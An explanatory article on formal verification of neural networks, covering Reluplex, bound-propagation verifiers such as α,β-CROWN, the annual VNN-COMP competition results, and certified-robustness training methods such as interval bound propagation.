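# Formal verification of neural networks: from Reluplex to bound propagation and certified robustness

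## What it means to verify a network, and how Reluplex did it

Formal verification of neural networks is the attempt to prove statements about how a trained network behaves. A typical statement covers every input in some region, such as every image that differs only slightly from a given photograph. The methods come from software and hardware verification. Researchers applied them to neural networks partly because of adversarial examples, which are inputs that a network misclassifies after changes too small for a person to notice. Engineers had also begun to consider networks for aircraft and cars, where good test results may not be enough. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), an early landmark from Stanford University, proved properties of networks about ten times larger than earlier exact methods could handle.

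### Networks, properties and counterexamples

Verification begins after training has set a neural network's weights, so a verifier treats the network as a fixed function f that takes a list of numbers and returns another list. Each layer of the network multiplies the numbers it receives by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each result, and then applies a nonlinear function to each. In this literature, that function is usually the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, defined as ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A ReLU is on when its input is positive, which it passes unchanged, and off when its input is negative, which it replaces with zero.

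A property, or specification, is a precise claim that every input in a stated region gives an output in a stated set. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, write the general form as

x ∈ D_in ⇒ f(x) ∈ D_out

where D_in is the region of inputs and D_out the set of permitted outputs. A counterexample is an input in the region whose output falls outside the permitted set. The most studied property is local robustness. Take an input c and a radius ε. The network is locally robust at c if it gives the same class to every x with ‖x − c‖ ≤ ε. The distance is often the largest change to any single input number, so that for an image no pixel may move by more than ε.

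A verifier is a program that tries to determine whether a network has a given property. It is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a counterexample. In practice, a complete verifier can run out of time and, like an incomplete one, fail to give an answer.

Testing can find counterexamples but cannot rule them out when the region contains infinitely many inputs. Engineers had run an earlier version of the Reluplex study's collision-avoidance system through 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues considered that insufficient for a neural network, because its inputs vary continuously and a fault could lie between any two tested points.

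### A network small enough to verify by hand

Consider a network with one input, one output and two ReLUs:

g(x) = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5), for x between −1 and 1.

The property is that g(x) stays below 0.6 over the whole interval. Each ReLU is either on or off, which gives four patterns, and within each pattern g is a straight line.

| ReLU(x) | ReLU(x − 0.5) | Where the pattern occurs | g(x) | Largest value |
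|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | x from −1 to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| on | off | x from 0 to 0.5 | x | 0.5 |
| on | on | x from 0.5 to 1 | 1 − x | 0.5 |
| off | on | nowhere: x would have to be below 0 and above 0.5 | – | – |

The largest value of g is 0.5, so the property holds. The stricter claim that g stays below 0.5 fails, but only at x = 0.5. Random testing would almost certainly miss that point, while the proof by cases finds it immediately.

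Each row of the table is a linear program, a problem of maximising a linear expression under linear constraints. Computers solve these quickly, even with many thousands of variables. The difficulty is the number of rows, because a network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ on/off patterns. Each aircraft network in the Reluplex study has 300 ReLUs, which gives up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰ patterns. Many of these will be impossible, like the fourth one here, but a solver has to establish which ones.

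### Why the worst case is hard

No method is likely to avoid this growth on every network. Katz and colleagues stated that deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. A problem is in the class NP if every "yes" answer has short evidence that a computer can check quickly. NP-complete problems are the hardest in the class, because a fast algorithm for any one of them would give fast algorithms for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists expect that no such algorithm exists.

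The hardness argument in the Reluplex paper translates 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, into a network. A 3-SAT formula consists of clauses, each of which joins three true/false variables (or their negations) with "or", and the task is to find values that make every clause true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the negation of q is 1 − q, and a clause with terms q₁, q₂ and q₃ becomes 1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃), which equals 1 if at least one term is 1 and 0 otherwise. A final node adds up the clause values, and the total equals the number of clauses exactly when all of them are true.

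The difficulty is that a network accepts any real number, so an input of 0.5 could count as half true. Katz and colleagues tried to exclude such values with an extra piece of network that computes max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε), requiring its output to lie between 0 and a tiny ε. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, pointed out that every x between 0 and 1 passes this test, so it excludes nothing. They replaced it with

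max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) − ½

which equals zero only at x = 0 and x = 1. (Katz and colleagues had by then repaired this part themselves, in a different way.)

The other half of the proof, that the problem is in NP, also had a gap. The original argument used the counterexample itself as the short evidence, without showing that its numbers can always be written compactly. Sälzer and Lange instead use the on/off pattern of the ReLUs, which leaves only a linear program to solve. The problem is therefore tractable if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, however large the rest of the network is.

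The theorem therefore stands, and a stronger version also holds. Their longer *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022) shows that the problem is already NP-hard for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output, like g but with more inputs and more ReLUs. It also remains NP-hard when the weights and biases are restricted to one negative value, zero and one positive value. These are worst-case results, so a solver could still do well on the networks people actually build, which is what Reluplex aimed to do.

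### How Reluplex works

The name Reluplex combines ReLU and simplex, the standard algorithm for linear programs. Simplex keeps a current value for every variable, lets some values violate their bounds temporarily, and repairs them one by one. It either finds values that satisfy all the constraints or shows that none exist. Simplex cannot handle a ReLU, because a ReLU is not linear. Reluplex extends simplex by letting values temporarily violate the ReLU constraints too.

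The solver looks for a counterexample. For g, that means an x between −1 and 1 with an output y of at least 0.6. Reluplex represents each ReLU by a pair of variables, one for its input (z) and one for its output (r), which gives these equations:

z₁ = x, z₂ = x − 0.5, y = r₁ − 2r₂, with r₁ and r₂ at least 0.

All of this is linear, but it leaves out the requirement that r₁ = ReLU(z₁) and r₂ = ReLU(z₂). Reluplex allows these equations to be violated during its search.

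A search by hand might start at x = 0, where y = 0. That is too low, so we raise r₁ to 0.6, which brings y to 0.6. The first pair is now inconsistent because z₁ is still 0. Setting z₁ to 0.6 moves x to 0.6 and z₂ to 0.1. This makes the second pair inconsistent, so we set r₂ to 0.1, and y falls to 0.4. Another round ends with x = 0.8 and y = 0.2. The next repair would need x = 1.2, which is outside the permitted interval. Each repair breaks another constraint, as expected when no counterexample exists. When one does exist, the repairs can reach it. Katz and colleagues work through a two-ReLU example in which the solver finds a solution without considering the on and off cases separately.

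If the repairs to one ReLU keep failing, Reluplex splits it. One branch assumes the ReLU is off and the other assumes it is on, so in each branch it becomes an ordinary linear constraint. Katz and colleagues chose a threshold of five repairs by experiment. In the worst case the solver splits every ReLU, which brings back the 2ⁿ cases but guarantees that the search finishes. The procedure is therefore sound and complete in exact arithmetic.

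Two further techniques avoid much of the splitting. The first derives tighter bounds from the equations as the search proceeds. In the example, r₁ = y + 2r₂, and since y is at least 0.6 and r₂ at least 0, r₁ must be at least 0.6. The first ReLU is therefore on and x is at least 0.6. Then z₂ is at least 0.1, so the second ReLU is on too. With both on, y = 1 − x, which is at most 0.4 and contradicts the requirement that y be at least 0.6. This proves the property without any splits. On the aircraft networks, Katz and colleagues often found that after splitting about 10% of the ReLUs, the derived bounds fixed all the others. The second technique, conflict analysis, traces a contradiction back to the split that caused it, so that the solver can discard several later splits together.

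### The aircraft networks

The test case was a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers had stored the system's decisions in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about fitting it on certified aircraft hardware. They had explored replacing the table with 45 small networks that need less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers and takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the angle to it, its heading, and both aircraft's speeds. The network outputs a score for each of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score. Each of the 45 networks covers one combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values for the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation.

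Katz and colleagues first compared Reluplex with general-purpose solvers on eight simple queries, with a limit of four hours each. Reluplex solved all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds. They also tested four SMT solvers, which combine logical case-splitting with arithmetic. CVC4 and Z3 solved none of the queries, and Yices and MathSat solved two each. The commercial optimiser Gurobi solved three in a second each and timed out on the rest. All eight queries had solutions, so the comparison measured how fast the tools find a satisfying input, but not how fast they prove that none exists, which is usually harder.

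The main experiment did include such proofs. It used ten properties, each with exact numerical limits. Property 1, for example, requires the score for "clear of conflict" to be at most 1,500 when the intruder is at least 55,947.691 feet away and flying at no more than 60 feet per second, while the system's own aircraft is flying at at least 1,145 feet per second.

| Property | Situation and required output | Networks | Result | Hours | Splits |
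|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distant, much slower intruder: "clear" scores at most 1,500 | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 110 | 1,522,384 |
| 2 | Same situation: "clear" is never the worst advisory | 36 | 1 proved, 35 counterexamples | 23 | 372,903 |
| 3 | Intruder straight ahead and approaching: "clear" is not the best advisory | 42 | all proved | 8 | 52,080 |
| 4 | Intruder straight ahead, moving away more slowly: "clear" is not the best advisory | 42 | all proved | 3 | 23,940 |
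| 5 | Near intruder approaching from the left: strong right | 1 | proved | 5 | 58,914 |
| 6 | Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear" | 1 | proved | 50 | 548,496 |
| 7 | Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | timed out | – | – |
| 8 | Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear" or "weak left" | 1 | counterexample | 11 | 116,697 |
| 9 | Nearby intruder after "weak right": strong left | 1 | proved | 28 | 227,002 |
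| 10 | Far-away intruder: "clear" | 1 | proved | 6 | 88,520 |

A million and a half splits takes a lot of computing, but it is a tiny fraction of the worst case of 2³⁰⁰, and the deepest chain of nested splits averaged no more than 69 in any row. Practical networks did need far fewer splits than the worst case, as hoped, at least at this size. The solver ran out of time on property 7, whose region covers nearly the whole input space.

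The counterexample to property 8 exposed a real disagreement between a network and the lookup table. Simulations had already shown signs of it, and Katz and colleagues said that retraining would address it. They judged the 35 failures of property 2 acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, and after an earlier turn this bias can make them rank "clear" last even when the intruder is far away. Property 2 as written did not capture what the engineers wanted in that case.

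The study also tested local robustness at five arbitrary points of one network. Running time rose steeply with the radius. For one of the points, Reluplex needed 6 seconds to prove robustness at a radius of 0.01 and about four hours at 0.1. A larger region leaves more ReLUs undecided, and those add to the solver's work. All 45 networks are still used as a benchmark, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists them in 186 separate problems.

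### The mixed-integer route, and Marabou

Another exact method hands the whole problem to an optimiser that accepts both ordinary variables and variables restricted to whole numbers. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, encode a ReLU with input z and output r as follows. Suppose that z lies between a lower bound l and an upper bound u. Add a switch a that may only be 0 or 1, and require

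r ≥ 0, r ≥ z, r ≤ u·a, r ≤ z − l·(1 − a).

If a = 0, the first and third constraints force r to be 0. If a = 1, the second and fourth force r to equal z. The second ReLU of g has an input between −1.5 and 0.5, so its last two constraints are r ≤ 0.5a and r ≤ z + 1.5(1 − a).

A ReLU needs a switch only if it is unstable, meaning its input can be either negative or positive within the region. If l is at least 0, the ReLU is always on, and if u is at most 0, it is always off. Good bounds therefore eliminate many of the switches before the search starts. When Tjeng and colleagues replaced the separate values of l and u with a single symmetric bound, the mean time per image rose from 3.5 seconds to 4,598 seconds. Katz and colleagues had given Gurobi a very large constant in place of both bounds, which may partly explain why Gurobi did poorly against Reluplex.

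On classifiers of handwritten digits, Tjeng and colleagues found the smallest change that causes a chosen misclassification two to three orders of magnitude faster than Reluplex, whose times they took from an earlier publication. The time depends on the number of unstable ReLUs. Two of their networks had the same architecture, with 4,804 ReLUs, but were trained differently. One averaged 121 unstable ReLUs and took 3.5 seconds per image, while the other averaged 546 and took 136 seconds. Their largest network had 107,496 ReLUs, and the solver hit its time limit on only 0.31% of the images. Comparing that size with the 300 ReLUs in the networks Reluplex verified overstates the progress, because the larger network had been trained to be provably robust, and it misclassified 73% of its test images even without perturbation.

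Reluplex grew into Marabou, a tool that first appeared in 2019 as a rewrite of the algorithm. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) reports that a procedure called DeepSoI has since replaced Reluplex as the default. DeepSoI adds up the amounts by which all the ReLU pairs disagree and tries to reduce the total to zero. It uses the same measure to choose which ReLU to split. At every step of the search, Marabou also carries bounds through the network layer by layer, a technique known as bound propagation. Version 2.0 was at least ten times faster than an early version on 263 of 745 problems.

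### Whether the proofs can be trusted

All of these guarantees assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Reluplex used floating-point numbers for speed. It checked the accumulated error every 5,000 steps, but Katz and colleagues acknowledged that this did not guarantee soundness. Rounding errors can be exploited to make a verifier's result wrong. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) darkened images until Tjeng and colleagues' verifier only just certified them, then found images within the certified radius that the running network classified differently. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) built networks whose actual robustness differs from the robustness the verifier computes.

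One response is to make the verifier produce a proof that a separate program can check. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) records the case splits as a tree and attaches to each final case a short derivation of its contradiction. For g with both ReLUs on, that would be "x ≥ 0.5 and 1 − x ≥ 0.6 cannot both hold". Marabou produced these proofs for 113 of 180 ACAS Xu problems. Only the checker then has to be trusted, and *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) argues that it is simple enough to verify formally. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) builds the proof from a simplified network, so that any verifier can do the initial search.

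A certificate still applies to an idealised network with exact arithmetic, while the deployed code also rounds. Manino and colleagues tested eight general software verifiers, which can account for rounding, on 912 programs containing neural-network code. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11% of the programs and a wrong one on 3%.

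## Bounding a network's outputs, and splitting when the bounds are too loose

Exact search is slow because a network has so many on/off patterns. A verifier can avoid much of this search by computing an upper bound on the output. If the bound is below the limit in the property, the property holds, even if the true maximum is much lower than the bound. This method is fast and sound but incomplete, since a bound above the limit doesn't show whether the property holds. The strongest current verifiers therefore compute bounds first and split the problem into cases only where the bounds are too loose.

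### Bounding the small network

The earlier example, g(x) = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5), has a true maximum of 0.5 for x between −1 and 1. The property to verify is that g(x) stays below 0.6.

The simplest method carries a range of possible values through the network, one operation at a time. ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1, and ReLU(x − 0.5) lies between 0 and 0.5, so g is at most 1 − 2·0 = 1, which is too high to prove the property. The bound is loose because the method treats the two ReLUs as unrelated. No single input makes the first ReLU 1 and the second 0, since the first reaches 1 only at x = 1, where the second is 0.5.

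Linear bounds keep the connection to x. They replace each ReLU with a straight line that stays above or below it over the whole range. The first ReLU increases g, so an upper bound on g needs a line above it, and the lowest one is (x + 1)/2. The second ReLU decreases g, so it needs a line below it. Any line α(x − 0.5) with a slope α between 0 and 1 will do. Together they give

g(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 − 2α(x − 0.5) = (0.5 − 2α)x + 0.5 + α.

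With α = 0, this line is highest at x = 1, where it equals 1, so the bound is no better than the one from intervals. Increasing α lowers the line at x = 1 and raises it at x = −1. At α = 0.25 the x terms cancel and the bound is 0.75 everywhere. Larger values of α loosen the bound again, to 3 at α = 1.

The best linear bound is still above 0.6, so the next step is to split on the sign of x. If x is negative, both ReLUs are off and g is 0. If x is at least 0, the first ReLU equals x exactly, so its upper line no longer overestimates it. The bound becomes

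g(x) ≤ x − 2α(x − 0.5) = (1 − 2α)x + α,

which is 0.5 everywhere when α = 0.5. Both cases are below 0.6, which proves the property. The slope does need tuning again after the split, because keeping α = 0.25 would leave the bound at 0.75.

### CROWN, α-CROWN and β-CROWN

CROWN, a method from 2018, applies linear bounds to networks with many layers. For an unstable ReLU with input z between l and u, and output r, it uses

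αz ≤ r ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), with α between 0 and 1.

The upper line is furthest from the ReLU at z = 0, where the gap is −lu/(u − l). Narrower ranges therefore give tighter bounds, and a stable ReLU needs no approximation.

CROWN works backwards from the output, which is a weighted sum of the last layer's ReLUs. For an upper bound, it replaces each ReLU with a positive weight by its upper line and each ReLU with a negative weight by its lower line. The result is a linear expression in the inputs of those ReLUs, which are themselves weighted sums of the layer before. CROWN substitutes those sums and repeats until only the network's inputs remain. It then sets each input to whichever end of its range makes the total largest. Effects that reach the output through different neurons can cancel during the substitutions, as the x terms did in g. The method needs l and u for every hidden neuron, so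 it first runs the same calculation on the earlier layers.

α-CROWN tunes the slopes by gradient steps, much as training tunes a network's weights. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the tuning can stop at any point without losing soundness.

To make the method complete, verifiers combine it with branch and bound. Like Reluplex, they split unstable ReLUs into on and off cases. They bound each case and split again wherever the bound is still too loose. The choice of ReLU affects how long this takes. Verifiers commonly estimate how much each split would improve the bound, and some then compute actual bounds for the best few candidates. For networks with few inputs, some tools split the input ranges instead.

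The split in g only shortened the input interval, but a split on a hidden neuron usually constrains several inputs jointly, and CROWN cannot use such a constraint. Suppose a network has inputs p and q between −1 and 1, and the current case assumes p − q ≥ 0. Without that constraint, 2q − p can reach 3, at q = 1 and p = −1, but the case excludes that point. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) solves this problem with multipliers. Here it would add β(p − q) to 2q − p, for some β ≥ 0. The added term is never negative in this case, so an upper bound on the sum is also an upper bound on 2q − p. With β = 1 the sum is q, which is at most 1, the true maximum. The method tunes the β values together with the slopes. If the constraints of a case contradict each other, large multipliers can push the bound down without limit, and the verifier can discard the case.

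Earlier branch-and-bound verifiers passed these constraints to linear-programming solvers, which are hard to run in parallel on graphics processors (GPUs). Bound propagation consists mostly of matrix multiplications, which GPUs do quickly, and one GPU can bound many cases at once. Wang and colleagues found their method up to about 1,000 times faster than branch and bound with linear programs. Their method became the core of α,β-CROWN, the verifier that has led the field's annual competition in recent years.

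Other groups developed closely related methods. AI2 and DeepPoly use abstract interpretation, a technique from program analysis that runs a program on whole sets of values at once. AI2 encloses the values in zonotopes, shapes whose opposite sides are parallel, while DeepPoly bounds each ReLU with separate upper and lower lines, as CROWN does. ReluVal and its successor Neurify use symbolic intervals, whose endpoints are formulas in the inputs, and split the problem when the bounds are too loose. α,β-CROWN is built on the library auto_LiRPA, which extends linear bounds to convolutional and recurrent networks, transformers, and many functions other than ReLU.

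### The relaxation barrier

No choice of slope brings the upper bound on g below 0.75 without a split. The tightest convex region around a single unstable ReLU is a triangle, bounded by r ≥ 0, r ≥ z and the upper line. At x = 0.5, these triangles allow ReLU(x) to be 0.75 and ReLU(x − 0.5) to be 0, so any method that relies only on the triangles cannot rule out an output of 0.75.

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, proved that a family of methods including CROWN, DeepPoly and Neurify cannot give tighter bounds than a linear program that uses all the triangles. The family also includes methods that solve the dual problem, in which the verifier searches for the best multipliers on the constraints instead of the worst input.

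The fast methods do not always reach that limit, so better optimisation might still have helped. To find out how much, Salman and colleagues solved the linear programs exactly for every neuron, which took more than 22 years of processor time. The table gives their results for three handwritten-digit classifiers, each with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The percentages are robust error, the share of test images that the network misclassifies either unchanged or after some change within the radius. An attack gives a lower bound on this error, and the relaxations give upper bounds.

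| Training method and radius | Attack | Exact solver, one-hour limit | Best triangle bound | Fast bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 0.03 | 20.37% | 20.43–48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| On adversarial examples, 0.1 | 15.86% | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| For provable robustness, 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

For the first two networks, the extra computation improved the fast bound by only about ten percentage points and left it far above what the exact solver could establish. For the third network, which had been trained so that a relaxation would work well on it, even the fast bound is close to the true value.

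Splitting gets past the barrier because it changes the triangles. Once x is at least 0, ReLU(x) equals x, so it can no longer be 0.75 at x = 0.5. Constraints that cover several neurons together can also get past the barrier. The smallest convex region that contains every possible combination of x, ReLU(x) and ReLU(x − 0.5) has corners at x = −1, 0, 0.5 and 1, where g equals 0, 0, 0.5 and 0. A linear expression reaches its maximum at a corner, so this region gives the exact maximum of 0.5 without a split. Finding such a region for a whole network is as hard as the original problem, so practical methods look for a few useful constraints. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) describes another way past the barrier, which still treats one neuron at a time but relaxes each ReLU together with the weighted sum that feeds it.

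Recent versions of α,β-CROWN add such constraints, known as cutting planes, during the search. *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) describes BICCOS, which derives them from cases the verifier has already settled. If one combination of on and off neurons contains no counterexample, the verifier can exclude that combination everywhere else. A 2025 addition, Clip-and-Verify, removes parts of a case that cannot contain a counterexample and tightens the bounds on hidden neurons. Its developers say it cut the number of cases and the running time by more than half on one set of control problems. In 2026, CORA, a verifier from the Technical University of Munich, applied a similar idea by repeatedly shrinking the input region around the inputs that could still be unsafe.

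### The annual competition

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has compared verifiers every year since 2020. All tools read networks and properties in the same file formats, and the organisers run them on rented machines of equal cost, with or without a GPU. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150, and giving no answer scores 0. The organisers scale the totals on each benchmark proportionally so that the best tool gets 100, which means a benchmark with 1,080 problems counts as much as one with 12.

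The regular track in 2026 had 24 benchmarks and 3,373 problems. Ladner and colleagues give these results:

| Tool | Score | Problems settled | Properties proved | Incorrect results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1,982 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 1,947 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 1,586 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 1,639 | 94 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,991 | 1,028 | 0 |
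| CORA | 1,055.5 | 1,776 | 878 | 1 |
| Bright | 1,000.5 | 2,048 | 1,026 | 0 |
| n2v | 984.5 | 1,677 | 632 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 544 | 14 |
| ACT | 650.3 | 1,558 | 799 | 10 |
| nnenum | 489.3 | 1,378 | 683 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 450.8 | 559 | 204 | 2 |
| Agate | 0 | 254 | 254 | 955 |

α,β-CROWN settled 94% of the problems. It first won the competition in 2021 and has won each of the last three, including the 2025 edition that Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Vibecheck came close on its first appearance. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool, and it combines most of the techniques described above.

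α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT each settled all 186 problems involving the aircraft networks from the Reluplex study, within a limit of 116 seconds per problem. Reluplex had timed out on some of these problems.

Comparing SuperSimple with α,β-CROWN gives an idea of how much splitting matters. SuperSimple is a deliberately basic tool that searches for counterexamples, then tries CROWN and α-CROWN, without splitting. It proved 544 properties, against 1,982 for α,β-CROWN, but it entered only 17 benchmarks. On the 12 benchmarks where SuperSimple proved anything, α,β-CROWN proved 1,308 properties. SuperSimple proved 54 properties on the aircraft networks, where α,β-CROWN proved 139, but on a malware classifier it proved 120 to α,β-CROWN's 121, so some benchmarks hardly need splitting. SuperSimple also ran without a GPU, which may account for part of the difference.

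### Wrong answers

Most of the incorrect results came from a few tools. Agate's 955 came largely from a late bug that made its counterexamples invalid. NeuralSAT made 86 of its 94 errors on one benchmark of sentence classifiers, and scored zero there despite settling 89% of the problems.

Usually nobody knows the right answer in advance, so the organisers count a proof as correct unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. This can let unsound answers through. SobolBox, for example, samples the network's outputs and reports a property as proved when the samples suggest that it holds. Its developer describes these answers as unsound, but they still earned points. On a vision-transformer benchmark, ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. No tool found a counterexample on that benchmark, so the organisers could not check ACT's answers on the 77 problems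 that α,β-CROWN did not prove.

Two benchmarks address this. One encodes logical formulas as networks to create problems with known answers, and all 14 of SuperSimple's errors occurred there. The other, SoundnessBench, plants counterexamples that standard attacks are unlikely to find. The α,β-CROWN team proposed SoundnessBench, and α,β-CROWN's only wrong answer was on it.

Because of rounding, a counterexample can break a property on one machine and satisfy it on another. In 2025 Kaulen and colleagues therefore published two rankings, one with no tolerance and one that accepted counterexamples within 0.000001 of breaking the property. α,β-CROWN won both, but SobolBox's incorrect results rose from 55 without the tolerance to 437 with it. A tolerance can also make a true property look false. Since 2026, the organisers have required the input to lie exactly within the stated region, and they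 recompute the output with a fixed version of standard software. If the output breaks the property only when they allow an error of 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the counterexample does not count against another tool's proof.

### What the rankings leave out

Developers can see the benchmarks beforehand and tune their tools to them, but must fix their settings before the organisers release the final test problems. Someone who downloads a verifier for a new network starts without this tuning. König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, tested eight complete verifiers with their default settings on 79 image classifiers. Of 2,500 problems on ReLU networks for handwritten digits, at least one of the five CPU tools solved 1,913, but all five solved only 42. The three GPU tools overlapped more, as at least one solved 2,308 and all three solved 948.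 A total score doesn't show this overlap, so a tool that ranks low overall may still solve problems that the winner cannot.

The 94% also depends on the choice of benchmarks. Participants propose many of them and vote on which ones enter the regular track, so the figure covers problems that verifier developers consider worth attempting. The set also changes from year to year. α,β-CROWN scored 1,566.9 in 2025 and 2,344.0 in 2026, but the first total came from 16 benchmarks and the second from 24. Kaulen and colleagues suggested adding benchmarks designed to track progress between years and tuning the tools less.

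## Building networks whose robustness can be certified

The verifiers described so far analyze networks that have already been trained. They cannot certify most image classifiers, because ordinary training produces networks that are not robust. *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2017) gives the example of a small network that misclassifies only 1.07% of handwritten digits. If an attacker may change every pixel by up to 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, a standard attack raises the error to 81.68%. The paper's upper bound on the error is 100%, so it does not guarantee that the network will classify any of the digits correctly under attack.

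Training on adversarial examples makes a network more robust, but this robustness is still hard to prove. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) trained a network this way on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. It classified 88.67% of the test images correctly, and 72.41% under attack at a radius of 2/255, which is two steps of pixel brightness. They ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on the first ten images with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, and it certified none.

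These results use three measures. Standard accuracy is the share of unchanged test images that the network classifies correctly. Accuracy under attack is the share that it still classifies correctly when a particular attack searches for harmful changes within the radius. Certified accuracy is the share that the network classifies correctly and that a verifier proves locally robust at that radius. The true robust accuracy lies between the last two, since attacks can miss counterexamples and verifiers can fail to find proofs. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) shows an image of an eight that the network still classified correctly under a 200-step attack from ten random starting points, although exhaustive search found a permitted change that made the network classify it as a two.

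### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly the network's scores fit the correct label. Certified training instead reduces the loss at the worst input in the region. Computing this loss exactly is as hard as verification, so the methods use an upper bound. They give the correct class its lowest possible score and every other class its highest, and compute the loss from those scores. If the correct class still has the highest score, the image is certified.

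Wong and Kolter based their bound on the linear program that replaces each unstable ReLU with a triangle. Solving that program for every training image would take too long, but every linear program has a dual problem, and any permitted solution of the dual gives a valid bound. They showed that the dual can be written as a network almost identical to the one that computes gradients in ordinary training, so a single backward pass gives the bound. On the digit classifier, the bound on the error under attack fell from 100% to 5.82%, while the error on unaltered images rose from 1.07% to 1.80%. The best attack produced an error of 4.11%, so the bound was fairly close to the true error under attack.

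The method was slow because it also needs bounds on every hidden neuron, and computing them takes one pass through the network for each input number and another for each unstable neuron. Training the digit classifier took about five hours on one GPU, 100 to 1,000 times as long as ordinary training.

### DeepMind's programme

A DeepMind group that included Pushmeet Kohli was also working on the same problem. In *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks*, Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues (2018) bounded the largest possible violation of a property by using multipliers on the constraints that link the layers. The method can stop at any time and still give a valid bound, and it handles activation functions other than ReLU. In a follow-up, *Training verified learners with learned verifiers* (2018), a second network learned to choose the multipliers during training.

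Gowal and colleagues then got better results with the simplest bounds. Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes the intervals described earlier with two matrix multiplications per layer, one for their centres and one for their widths, so it takes about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network.

Earlier attempts to train with these bounds had been unstable. Gowal and colleagues solved this with a gradual schedule. Their loss is

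κ · (ordinary loss) + (1 − κ) · (worst-case loss).

The weight κ falls from 1 to ½ while the radius grows from 0 to its target, so the network learns to classify before it becomes certifiable. One pass through the digit data took 3.5 seconds, compared with 1.5 seconds for ordinary training and two minutes for a faster version of Wong and Kolter's method.

On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255, certified accuracy rose from the previous best of 21.78% to 32.04%. The 32.04% figure came from an exact solver, but the interval bounds alone certified 31.56%. Training had adapted the network to the method, so bounds that are loose on most networks were nearly exact on this one. The group also trained the first certified network for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, using images reduced to 64 × 64 pixels. Its certified accuracy was only 6.13% at 1/255, and its standard accuracy was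 15.96%, compared with 51.16% under ordinary training.

IBP outlasted the dual methods. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, report that the leading certified-training methods all rely on IBP. Bunel, Dvijotham and Stanforth helped develop IBP and later MTL-IBP, one of the strongest current methods.

### Why looser bounds train better

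Surprisingly, the loosest bounds give the best networks. Melis and colleagues cite two explanations. One is that tighter relaxations can make the loss jump, which makes it harder to minimise. A common version of CROWN, for example, gives the lower line of a ReLU a slope of 1 if the upper end of the input range is further from zero than the lower end, and 0 otherwise. A tiny change in the weights can switch the slope and make the bound jump, which doesn't happen with interval bounds.

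The other explanation is that interval training, unlike training with other relaxations, produces networks on which interval bounds are tight. For the small network g, the interval bound was too high because it did not account for the cancellation between the two ReLUs. Training can lower such a bound by making the network rely less on cancellation between neurons. This also limits what the network can compute, which probably contributes to the poor standard accuracy.

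Newer methods therefore mix interval bounds with adversarial training. SABR first runs an attack to find a harmful input, then computes interval bounds only for a small box around it. The width of the box, as a fraction τ of the full region, sets the balance between certification and accuracy. MTL-IBP adds two losses:

α · (worst-case loss from IBP) + (1 − α) · (loss on an adversarial example).

Both losses can be lower than the true worst-case loss, so a low training loss does not prove that a network is robust. After training, a complete verifier such as α,β-CROWN provides the proofs.

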